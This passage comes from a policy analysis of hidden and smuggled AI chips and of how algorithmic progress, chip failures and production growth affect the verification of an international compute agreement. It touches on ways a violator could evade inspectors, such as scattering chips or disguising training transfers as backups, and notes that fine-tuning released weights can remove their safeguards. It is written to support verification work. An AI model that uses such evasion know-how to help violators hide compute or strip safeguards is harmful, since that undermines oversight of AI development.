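Errors this large in production estimates make it impossible to count smuggled chips by subtracting known holdings from total sales. Researchers instead look for evidence of smuggling. The most thorough attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

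Epoch AI estimated the volume of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it collected indictments and press investigations alleging that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, went missing or left their legal supply chain. It then adjusted for false allegations and for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips are detected, and got a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each probably handled, and got 700,000. The combined median falls between the two.

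The agreement between the methods is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on guesses about what nobody has seen. Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged computing power. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inspection of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. If the gap of about 50,000 has an innocent explanation, the total would drop considerably.

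Earlier estimates were lower but had wide, overlapping ranges. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 figure at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria extended that work through 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

Customs records also suggest that chips are being diverted to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At roughly $40,000 per GPU for a complete server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 GPUs. Some of these may be the chips in the criminal cases, so the figures cannot be added. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and judged that its findings "almost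 certainly understate" the volume diverted.

Chips can go missing in ways other than smuggling. Koopmanschap and Barten expected on the order of a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and some of those may be smuggled chips that were first recorded as sales to a front company.

Most of the smuggled chips are recent:

| Year smuggled | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main generations |
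|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | About 83% Hopper (H100 and H200), the rest mostly A100 |
| 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | Roughly half Hopper, half Blackwell |

About three-quarters of this computing power entered China in 2025. A cut-off at January 2023 would exempt almost none of it, and a five-year window would not exempt the Blackwells until around 2030. A two-year window would let inspectors stop searching for these chips by the end of 2027, but by then it would also exempt all 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. An age rule therefore does little about chips that smugglers have already hidden.

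The amount of smuggling in 2026 is unclear. Epoch AI notes that the United States has loosened its export controls on paper and that prosecutors have disrupted several large operations, both of which could reduce smuggling.

### Dilution within one country

World totals may also be the wrong comparison for a hidden Chinese stock. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Selling a million H100-equivalents to an American cloud company reduces the hidden stock's share of the world total, but not its share of China's total.

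China's own production may also grow from a very low base. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Because of Huawei's memory shortage, smuggled Nvidia chips will remain a substantial part of Chinese computing power for longer than the world growth rate suggests.

### What could slow production

The age shares for future years depend on sales growth that may not last. If sales stayed at their end-2026 level, chips more than three years old would make up about 27% of the world's computing power at the end of 2029, compared with 6.4% at 2.5-fold growth.

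Factory capacity could limit AI chip production. AI chips already bring in around a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). TSMC could make more of them by converting capacity that now makes phone and computer chips, but even if it converted everything, AI revenue could only about triple before the company needed new plants. Computing power can grow faster than factory output because each generation of chips is more powerful. When the total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled, the number of chips rose only about 65%.

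Over a longer period, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, expect shortages of skilled people to restrict manufacturing, and conclude that factories are unlikely to supply more than 10^36 FLOP of cumulative computing by 2034. This ceiling is too high to be of much use to an inspector. A stock of 50 million H100-equivalents that grew 2.5-fold every year until the end of 2034 would have performed about 3 × 10^33 FLOP at peak 16-bit speed, hundreds of times below the ceiling.

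Memory and packaging could restrict output sooner. Epoch AI found that shortages of high-bandwidth memory, and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, limited production in 2025 more than the supply of processor dies did. Such shortages take time to relieve. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that expansion increasingly requires new fabrication plants and large data centres, which companies must plan long before they know whether the investment will pay off.

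Electricity demand is rising more slowly than computing power. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, a 2.5-fold annual increase in computing power requires about 1.8 times as much electricity each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the rated power of all the chips it tracked at over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026. At that pace, the chips would need about 32 gigawatts two years later, and the data centres housing them would need roughly double that. Money may run short before electricity does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would increasingly depend on borrowing or other outside finance.

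None of these limits has clearly slowed sales yet, but a treaty cap on production could slow them at once. Negotiators could then no longer base a cut-off age on the 2.5-fold trend.

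## Which chips train leading models, and how much computing a given capability needs

Dilution leaves old chips with a small share of world computing power, but it doesn't show whether anyone could still train a leading model on them. Developers' hardware choices provide some evidence.

### How long a chip design stays in use

Epoch AI measured the "frontier lifespan" of commercial AI chips, which is the time from a design's release to the publication of the last leading model trained on it. A model counted as leading if its training compute was among the ten largest at publication. The sample contained 149 such models and 14 chip designs. Epoch AI set aside two designs that developers had used within the previous seven months, because their lifespans might not be over.

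The five remaining designs from the V100 onwards had a median lifespan of 3.9 years, ranging from 2.3 to 4.5. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. Epoch AI also looked at a wider set of notable models, many of them smaller, and found one modern chip design still in use 6.5 years after its release.

The seven-month limit comes from the gaps between successive leading models trained on the same chip design. For the V100 and newer designs, 95% of gaps were shorter than seven months, so Epoch AI considers a design that has gone unused for that long unlikely to return. The evidence is weaker than the 95% suggests, because that figure covers only gaps that ended with another leading model. These designs trained about 65 leading models, with nearly 60 gaps between them, so about three gaps (5%) lasted seven months or longer. Five designs have stopped appearing altogether. On these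 rough numbers, a design went unused for seven months about eight times, and about three of those times it later trained another leading model.

The study records what developers prefer when they can buy newer chips. It also defines "leading" by rank, a standard that keeps rising. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, which is more than a 500-fold increase over 3.9 years. The 3.9-year figure measures relative relevance, because a chip that drops out of the top ten can still do everything it did before. To judge absolute relevance, inspectors need to know how much computing a given capability takes and how fast that amount is falling.

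### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate algorithmic progress from models' benchmark scores, training compute and release dates.

The simpler way to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls is to pick a benchmark score, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to their compute over time. Few models qualify at any one score, so the slope can be absurdly steep. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold drop every month for a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

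The other way is to fit an equation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale using their results on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that:

capability score = k × ln(F) + b

F is the model's training compute in FLOP, k is how much the score rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of:

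e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. The range is 1 to 50 when statistical uncertainty is included.

### Estimates from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

The best-known estimate of how fast compute requirements fall comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and is now mainly of historical interest. The study found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three, which matches the rate Scher and Thiergart cite. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of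 text. It excludes post-training, in which developers refine the model for particular tasks. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian organisation that studies how governments could restrain AI development. The paper applies the line-drawing method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median slope gives a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives nearly 60-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

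A critic of the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated its estimate of progress. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold, but the median was still 16-fold. The critic accepted that this objection was wrong but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks.

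Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI measures catch-up, which is how quickly the computing needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Latecomers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models because they wanted to measure how fast the best methods were improving. Catch-up is the better measure for untraced chips whose owner wants to copy an existing capability. An owner trying to surpass every existing model has no stronger model to learn from, so the slower rate from Ho and colleagues is more appropriate.

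Other work finds much slower progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using the methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, and better data contributed more than three times as much as better model designs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models also held for later ones, but in mathematical reasoning the attainable score kept rising.

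| Source | Yearly fall in training compute needed | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | about 3-fold | 1.5–64 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1–50 | Leading models, excluding known distilled ones |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2–200 | Catch-up, including post-training |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2–50 | Best guess for all training |
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 | Small pretraining runs, 2019–2025 |

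The computing needed to match an existing model probably falls several-fold a year, but the evidence is too poor to choose between 3-fold and 20-fold. Epoch AI's guess of 10-fold is a reasonable middle value, though its author says the guess might change from day to day.

### Two small models that caught up with larger ones

Two of Alibaba's Qwen models show what these rates mean for a given cluster. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on benchmarks. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, training the newer model took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a tenth as much as the older one. A thousand A100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about two years to train the older model and 72 days to train the newer one. The newer run would fit under the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, while the older one would be about eight times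 the cap.

EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a model from the South Korean company LG with only 1.2 billion weights, is a more extreme case. In July 2025 it passed 25 points on an index that averages ten benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B, the first model in MIRI's data to pass that score, did so a year earlier and took nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By MIRI's fitted line, the training compute needed for that score fell 210-fold in the year, to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A hundred A100s could do that much computing in six months, whereas Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. But the critic of MIRI's analysis could not explain EXAONE's result, and such a small model may do much worse on work that the index doesn't test.

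A low training cost can also leave out earlier spending. *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026) gives a reported cost of under $6 million for R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek's competitor to OpenAI's o1, on H800 chips that complied with American export controls. If a model learns from a larger one, its training compute usually excludes the compute used for the larger model. An owner of old chips can benefit from that earlier work only with access to the larger model or its outputs.

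### How far the gains depend on scale

Small developers may gain less from better algorithms than these estimates suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much extra compute it then needed. They also compared modern models with LSTMs, an older type of neural network, at several sizes.

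Most improvements saved the same modest proportion of compute at every size. The move from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text helped large models much more. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct from 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain over that period is 3,360-fold at 2023 training sizes, or about 2.1-fold a year, but might be only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP.

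This offers less protection against an untraced stock than it seems to. A single A100 at 40% of peak speed performs 10^16 FLOP in 80 seconds. The 2023 training size in the study is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which ten A100s could perform in four months. An owner with thousands of chips could therefore already get most of the gains the study describes. Future improvements could need still larger runs, but that is speculation. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the experiments, which stopped at around 10^18 FLOP.

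Scale matters more for the most capable models than for less capable ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models and found that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The compute used to train the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while shared algorithmic progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. But among major developers, the compute needed for a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold in little more than two years, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. When small developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

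### Does governing the moving frontier suffice?

These measurements suggest that a fixed stock of chips can train more capable models each year, as long as algorithms improve faster than the chips fail, even as it falls further behind the leaders. Much of the research is public, so the owner doesn't have to invent the improvements. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites rates of algorithmic improvement from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. It also describes an extreme case in which a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would make limits on computing power useless.

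*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* replies that the same advances keep the owners of large fleets ahead. This argument builds on *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given performance, and the performance effect raises what each can achieve with the compute they already have. Actors with the most compute also tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives them time to prepare, for example by using their models to find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

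An owner with a thousandth of the leaders' training compute could match their current models in about six years if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, in three years if it falls 10-fold, and in a little over two if it falls 20-fold. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most of the performance at the frontier, which supports the claim that the leaders would still be ahead by then.

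A lead is less useful when a fixed capability is dangerous. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, so a better model might not protect anyone from a pathogen that a worse one helped to design. Leaders might use their extra years to stockpile vaccines or detect outbreaks better, but they might also fail to find a defence. A lead can also shrink once models do a task nearly perfectly, because the leaders' additional compute then adds little and smaller actors catch up. For capabilities like these, the important date is when an untraced stock of chips can first reach them, however far ahead the leaders are.

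The reply fails more clearly if an agreement halts frontier AI development. A violator with 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% of peak speed, more than a hundred times the draft treaty's cap. The performance effect would then favour the violator. Compliant parties' existing models might remain better than the violator's for several years, but those parties could not train stronger ones in response.

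A halt might also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute would make some improvements harder both to discover and to use, because their benefits show up only at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past improvements may instead have depended on scale because researchers, whose budgets were growing, favoured methods that suit large runs. Under a lasting limit they might learn to get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett expects that a restraint lasting more than a few months would also need restrictions on research, and considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

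Aarne and Petrie propose that countries keep renegotiating the limits and tighten those on unmonitored clusters if small systems prove more dangerous than expected. That works for registered chips, but inspectors can't apply a tighter limit to chips they haven't found.

### Running existing models on old chips

Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run it afterwards. The weights of a top open model take up around one terabyte. Two servers with eight A100s each could hold them, with some room left for the working memory each request needs. A smaller model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each fits on one A100, so a stock of 10,000 A100s could run 10,000 copies, though more slowly than new chips would.

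There is practical evidence that old chips can do this work. Cao and colleagues ran language models on second-hand V100s for a year, and cloud customers were still paying for A100s in 2026. Better software and smaller models also make each old chip more useful. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributed a factor of about 3 to algorithms. With algorithms improving at that rate, an A100 could do about three times as much work of a given quality each year as it did the year before.

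Models that reason at length before answering offset part of this gain. Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B but cost more to run on the benchmarks, because it generated many more tokens. An owner of old chips who saves on training may therefore lose some of that saving because answers are slower and more expensive to generate.

If a dangerous model's weights are already circulating, an age cut-off designed around large training runs does almost nothing to contain it. Barnett concludes that inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters, and that preventing the model from being trained would be far cheaper.

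### Further training and research experiments

Further training of released weights, often called fine-tuning, needs much less compute than training a model from scratch. According to MIRI's analysis, post-training probably takes less than 10% of the compute used in pretraining in most cases. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 10% would be 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take a hundred A100s 72 days. Epoch AI cites a finding that individual post-training techniques usually improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A stock of chips too small to train a strong model could still be used to make a released one considerably more capable, or to remove its safeguards.

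Those figures are estimated from the size of the job, not measured on old hardware, which may run less efficiently. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect that even a few compromised chips could be used to break rules on fine-tuning. They rely on secure hardware to keep the weights of powerful models from people who shouldn't have them, but this doesn't help once a developer has released the weights.

Old chips are also good enough for many research experiments. The largest runs by Patel and Han used 10^19 FLOP, which would take one A100 about 22 hours. Their main comparison, which combined seven sets of training methods with seven text collections, would take about two weeks on the same chip. These estimates assume the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. Training small models is often less efficient, so the real times could be several times longer. Even so, a university department could afford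 the work, and a ban on algorithmic research would be hard to enforce by counting chips.

Small experiments can mislead, though. Developers once trained models on too little text for their size, partly because they followed advice based on experiments with small models. Someone with a few old chips could test data filters and minor design changes, but would struggle to tell which would still help in a training run a million times larger.

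### Training across separate sites

An owner can hide old chips more easily by scattering them across sites, but in ordinary training the sites would have to exchange corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits, one full set of corrections is 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes, while the calculation for each step may take only seconds, so the chips would be idle almost all the time.

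The sites can instead train separate copies of the model and combine them occasionally. If they did this once a day, the same transfer would take up little more than 1% of the time. But the copies drift apart between transfers, so the owner may need extra computation to reach the same quality. Scher and Thiergart think a state would accept a 30% penalty, but this is a judgement about the state's motives, and the actual penalty could be higher or lower.

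Each site also needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per weight, training a 70-billion-weight model takes at least 14 A100s per site. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Scher and Thiergart instead propose restricting connections, so that a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text. Customers could still use a model running there, but the group could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run.

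Both measures apply only to clusters that inspectors know about. To find hidden ones, Barnett suggests that internet providers look for unusual data transfers between sites, though a competent violator might disguise them. A daily transfer of 140 gigabytes would be easy to mistake for a company's file backup.

Aarne and Petrie think that training a very powerful model, by the standards of its time, across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible. A state with a few dozen server rooms and its own fibre connections would find distributed training much easier, so inspectors could not dismiss one of those rooms just because its chips were too old or too few to train a leading model alone.

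## Combining failure, growth and algorithmic progress in one calculation

Chip failures reduce an untraced stock's computing power, new production shrinks its share of the world total, and better algorithms increase what it can do. A simple model can show how these changes combine over several years. The model and the results calculated from it below are original illustrations, not published forecasts.

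### Two formulas

The model has three inputs:

- f is the annual failure rate.
- g is the factor by which the world's working computing power grows each year.
- a is the yearly algorithmic gain, the factor by which the computing needed for a fixed capability falls.

After t years, a fraction (1 − f)^t of the hidden chips still work, while the world total has grown by a factor of g^t. This gives the stock's relative relevance:

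share after t years = starting share × ((1 − f) / g)^t

For absolute relevance, failures multiply the stock's output by (1 − f) each year, and better algorithms divide the computing that the capability requires by a:

power to reach a fixed capability after t years = starting power × ((1 − f) × a)^t

World growth does not appear in the second formula. The stock gets weaker in absolute terms only if (1 − f) × a is less than 1. If 9% of chips fail each year, this happens only when algorithms improve by less than about 10% a year.

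### A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s

Suppose an agreement begins at the end of 2026, when the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents, and one government has hidden 100,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had this much computing power in total at the end of 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of this size would be difficult to conceal but do not rule it out.

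The example sets f to 9%, the pessimistic figure from Meta's Llama 3 run. It sets g to 2.5, the recent yearly growth in sales, and a to 3, the usual estimate for pretraining.

| Years after the start | Chips still working | Share of world computing power | Power to reach a fixed capability (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 1 | 91,000 | 0.073% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 83,000 | 0.026% | 7.5 |
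| 3 | 75,000 | 0.0096% | 20 |
| 5 | 62,000 | 0.0013% | 152 |

After three years, about 75% of the chips still work. Their share of world computing power has fallen about 21-fold, but their ability to reach a fixed capability has risen about 20-fold.

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take 146 days to do that much computing. Three years later, given the 20-fold rise, the 75,000 chips still working could train an equally capable model in about a week.

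The share is slightly too low at the start because the world total counts all chips sold, including new ones that are not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation.

### How long a share takes to shrink

Solving the share formula for time gives:

t = ln(starting share / target share) / ln(g / (1 − f))

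A stock that starts at 5% of the world total would take ln(10) / ln(2.5 / 0.91), or about 2.3 years, to fall to 0.5%. If no chips failed, it would take 2.5 years. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes from new production, and failures bring it forward by less than three months.

A 5% share at the end of 2026 would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than inspectors are likely to miss. By the time that share had shrunk to 0.5%, about 2 million of them would still work. An inspector who stopped searching then would be ignoring 20 times as much stock as in the previous example.

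### Three futures

**Continued growth, with every new chip tracked.** The results in the table apply to this case, in which the hidden stock is diluted fastest. But growth of 2.5-fold a year would take the world's stock from 50 million H100-equivalents to about 780 million in three years. Epoch AI says spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year and is not guaranteed to keep growing quickly after 2026. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that trend continued but spending stayed flat, the hidden stock's share would fall about fivefold in three years instead of 21-fold.

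**Capped production.** Suppose the parties hold production at its 2026 level of roughly 30 million H100-equivalents a year, and 9% of declared chips also fail each year. The world's working total would grow by 51% in the first year but only 21% in the third, so g has to be recalculated each year. After three years the total would be about 120 million, and the hidden stock's share would have fallen threefold, to 0.063%. A 5% share would take nine years to fall to 0.5%.

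A cap of 4.5 million chips a year would only replace the chips that fail, so the world total would stay at 50 million. A hidden stock's share of that total would fall by 9% a year as its own chips failed. The share would take 24 years to fall from 5% to 0.5%.

If factories stop making AI chips, the world total shrinks as chips fail, so g equals 1 minus the failure rate of declared chips. If declared and hidden chips fail at the same rate, the formula multiplies the hidden share by 0.91 / 0.91 = 1 each year, so that share stays at 0.2% for as long as any chips work.

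Declared chips might last longer, since the parties could switch them off and store them under supervision. If only 1% of them failed each year, compared with 9% of the hidden ones, the hidden share would fall by 8% a year and take 27 years to drop from 5% to 0.5%. This decline would not be very reassuring, because it would depend on declared chips that were sitting unused.

If the parties destroy declared chips, hidden chips become a larger share of the world total. Destroying 90% of declared chips would leave about 5 million chips in the world and immediately raise the share of the 100,000 hidden H100s from 0.2% to 2%. Destroying all declared chips would leave the violator with the only AI chips in the world.

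| Future | Hidden share after three years | Time for a 5% share to reach 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold growth, all new chips tracked | 0.0096% | 2.3 years |
| Production capped at 30 million a year | 0.063% | 9 years |
| Halt | 0.2% | never |
| Halt, with 90% of declared chips destroyed | 2% | never |

If a stays at 3, the stock's power to reach a fixed capability rises 20-fold over three years in all of these cases.

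The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let monitored chip production continue so that people can benefit from using the chips. It presents a ban on new AI chips as an alternative if monitoring proves infeasible. Continued production would keep reducing a hidden stock's share of the total, though the cap would still stop the parties from training stronger models on the extra chips.

### Missing 5% of a stock

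Agreements to destroy chips are attractive because inspectors can easily confirm that a chip no longer works and do not need to know what the remaining chips are calculating. However, the larger the share of chips destroyed, the more a counting error matters.

Suppose a country agrees to give up 90% of its chips, but inspectors never find 5% of the original stock. The country then has 15% of its original chips, made up of the 10% it is allowed and the 5% it has hidden. That is 50% more than the agreement intended, and a third of the remaining chips are unmonitored.

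The same 5% error would matter much less after a 50% cut, which would leave the country with 55% of its stock instead of 50%. After a 99% cut, the country would have 6% instead of 1%, six times the agreed amount. In general, if an agreement lets a country keep a share k of its stock and inspectors miss a share m, the country exceeds its allowance by a fraction m / k of that allowance.

Errors above 5% are plausible. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output alone differ by more than a tenth of China's stock. If inspectors missed a tenth of that stock, a 90% cut would leave China with twice its allowance.

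A small error in counting a large stock can also exceed everything a smaller party keeps. Bogaart and colleagues report estimates that the United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%. If both cut their stocks by 90%, China would keep 1% of the original world total. If the count missed 5% of the original American stock, the uncounted chips would make up 3.6% of that total. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to demand a very accurate count of American chips, including old ones.

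### Would a halt also slow algorithmic progress?

A halt might lower a as well as g, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. How much this would weaken a hidden stock depends on why algorithms have improved.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts two simplified equations. In the usual one, capability is A × T, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Better algorithms then help every developer in the same proportion. The alternative is an extreme case:

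capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, a developer needs more compute to benefit from them, so the owner of a fixed stock would stop gaining from new algorithms, and failures would gradually make the stock less capable.

Some evidence favours the second equation. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that rising compute budgets, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. Their results also depend on the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern models appears to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary Transformers. An owner who can't run larger training jobs each year would miss the part of the gain that comes from scale, so a = 3 may be too high for a fixed stock even without a halt.

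Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that algorithmic gains may be larger for developers with more compute. They leave measuring this effect to future work because they lack data on comparable models at very different scales.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work by Gundlach and colleagues that implies yearly algorithmic gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With a = 1.5, the effective computing power of the 100,000 H100s for reaching a fixed capability would rise 2.5-fold in three years. If algorithmic progress stopped, it would fall by 25% over the same period.

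Progress might continue under a halt, either because researchers turn to methods that suit small runs or because a hidden project uses AI models to do some of its research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that progress could accelerate without more staff or compute if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15% more productive. The paper puts the actual figure at about 9%, based on a survey of Anthropic engineers that probably overstates it. Below 15%, progress on fixed resources would slow over time but not stop. The productivity gain per point has probably been rising, though, so this comparison could soon be out of date.

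A halt would therefore probably reduce *a*, but *a* would have to fall below 1.1 before failures at 9% could make the hidden stock weaker. Limits on chips alone would bring *a* that low only if something close to the extreme equation were true.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time. Its last column gives the time until the hidden stock could train, within a year, a model that would take 10^29 FLOP with the methods available at the start. That is about 80 times what 100,000 H100s can do in a year at 40% of peak speed, so the waiting time is ln(80) / ln((1 − f) × a).

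| Input changed | Fall in share after three years | Rise in power after three years | Years until the 10^29 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (f = 9%, g = 2.5, a = 3) | 21-fold | 20-fold | 4.4 |
| f = 1% | 16-fold | 26-fold | 4.0 |
| f = 20% | 31-fold | 14-fold | 5.0 |
| f = 28% | 42-fold | 10-fold | 5.7 |
| g = 2 | 11-fold | 20-fold | 4.4 |
| g = 3.3 | 48-fold | 20-fold | 4.4 |
| a = 1.5 | 21-fold | 2.5-fold | 14 |
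| a = 10 | 21-fold | 750-fold | 2.0 |
| a = 20 | 21-fold | 6,000-fold | 1.5 |

The failure rate has little effect on the result. The 28% row uses a rate well above those in the fleet records, equivalent to an average life of three years. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years in its estimates of how many Nvidia chips exist, and Scher and colleagues describe the life cycle of AI chips as typically only a few years. Even if these figures referred to physical failure and chips lasted only three years on average, the stock's power would still rise tenfold in three years at a = 3. Only a steep rise in failures as chips wear out would change this result.

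For an agreement that aims to preserve a lead, g matters most. Its range is wider than the table shows, because the parties can choose to cap or halt production. The value of g also depends on which rival's computing power the hidden stock is compared with. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, faster than the world total. The hidden stock would shrink 85-fold in three years relative to a rival growing at that rate. If capacity to run AI agents kept growing at the 4.6-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI measured, the stock's share of that capacity would fall about 129-fold over the same period.

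For an agreement that aims to keep a fixed capability out of reach, the conclusion depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress, a, which also has the weakest evidence of the three parameters. Raising the failure rate, f, from 1% to 28% delays the 10^29 FLOP model by less than two years, whereas lowering a from 20 to 1.5 delays it by more than 12 years.

The high values of a should not be projected far ahead. A 6,000-fold rise in power would let the surviving chips match Grok 4 after 35 minutes of training, which is hard to believe. Rates that high may hold for a year or so after developers first reach a capability, then fall as the easy savings run out. Low values also need caution if the owner can use distillation.

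### What the model leaves out

The model treats all surviving chips as one cluster. If a thousand owners had 100 H100s each and could not connect them, each owner would need about 400 years to match Grok 4's training compute. Each could still perform about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, slightly more than the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Each job also has a minimum useful cluster size, below which the remaining chips are too slow or have too little memory. A stock close to that minimum could become useless for that job after a modest number of failures, which the smooth formulas do not capture.

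Algorithmic progress lowers this minimum. At a = 3, a job that needs 100,000 H100s at the start needs only 10,000 after 2.1 years and 1,000 after 4.2. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". For satellites it is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so within a few years a violator could move the job from a site that is hard to hide to one that satellites may miss.

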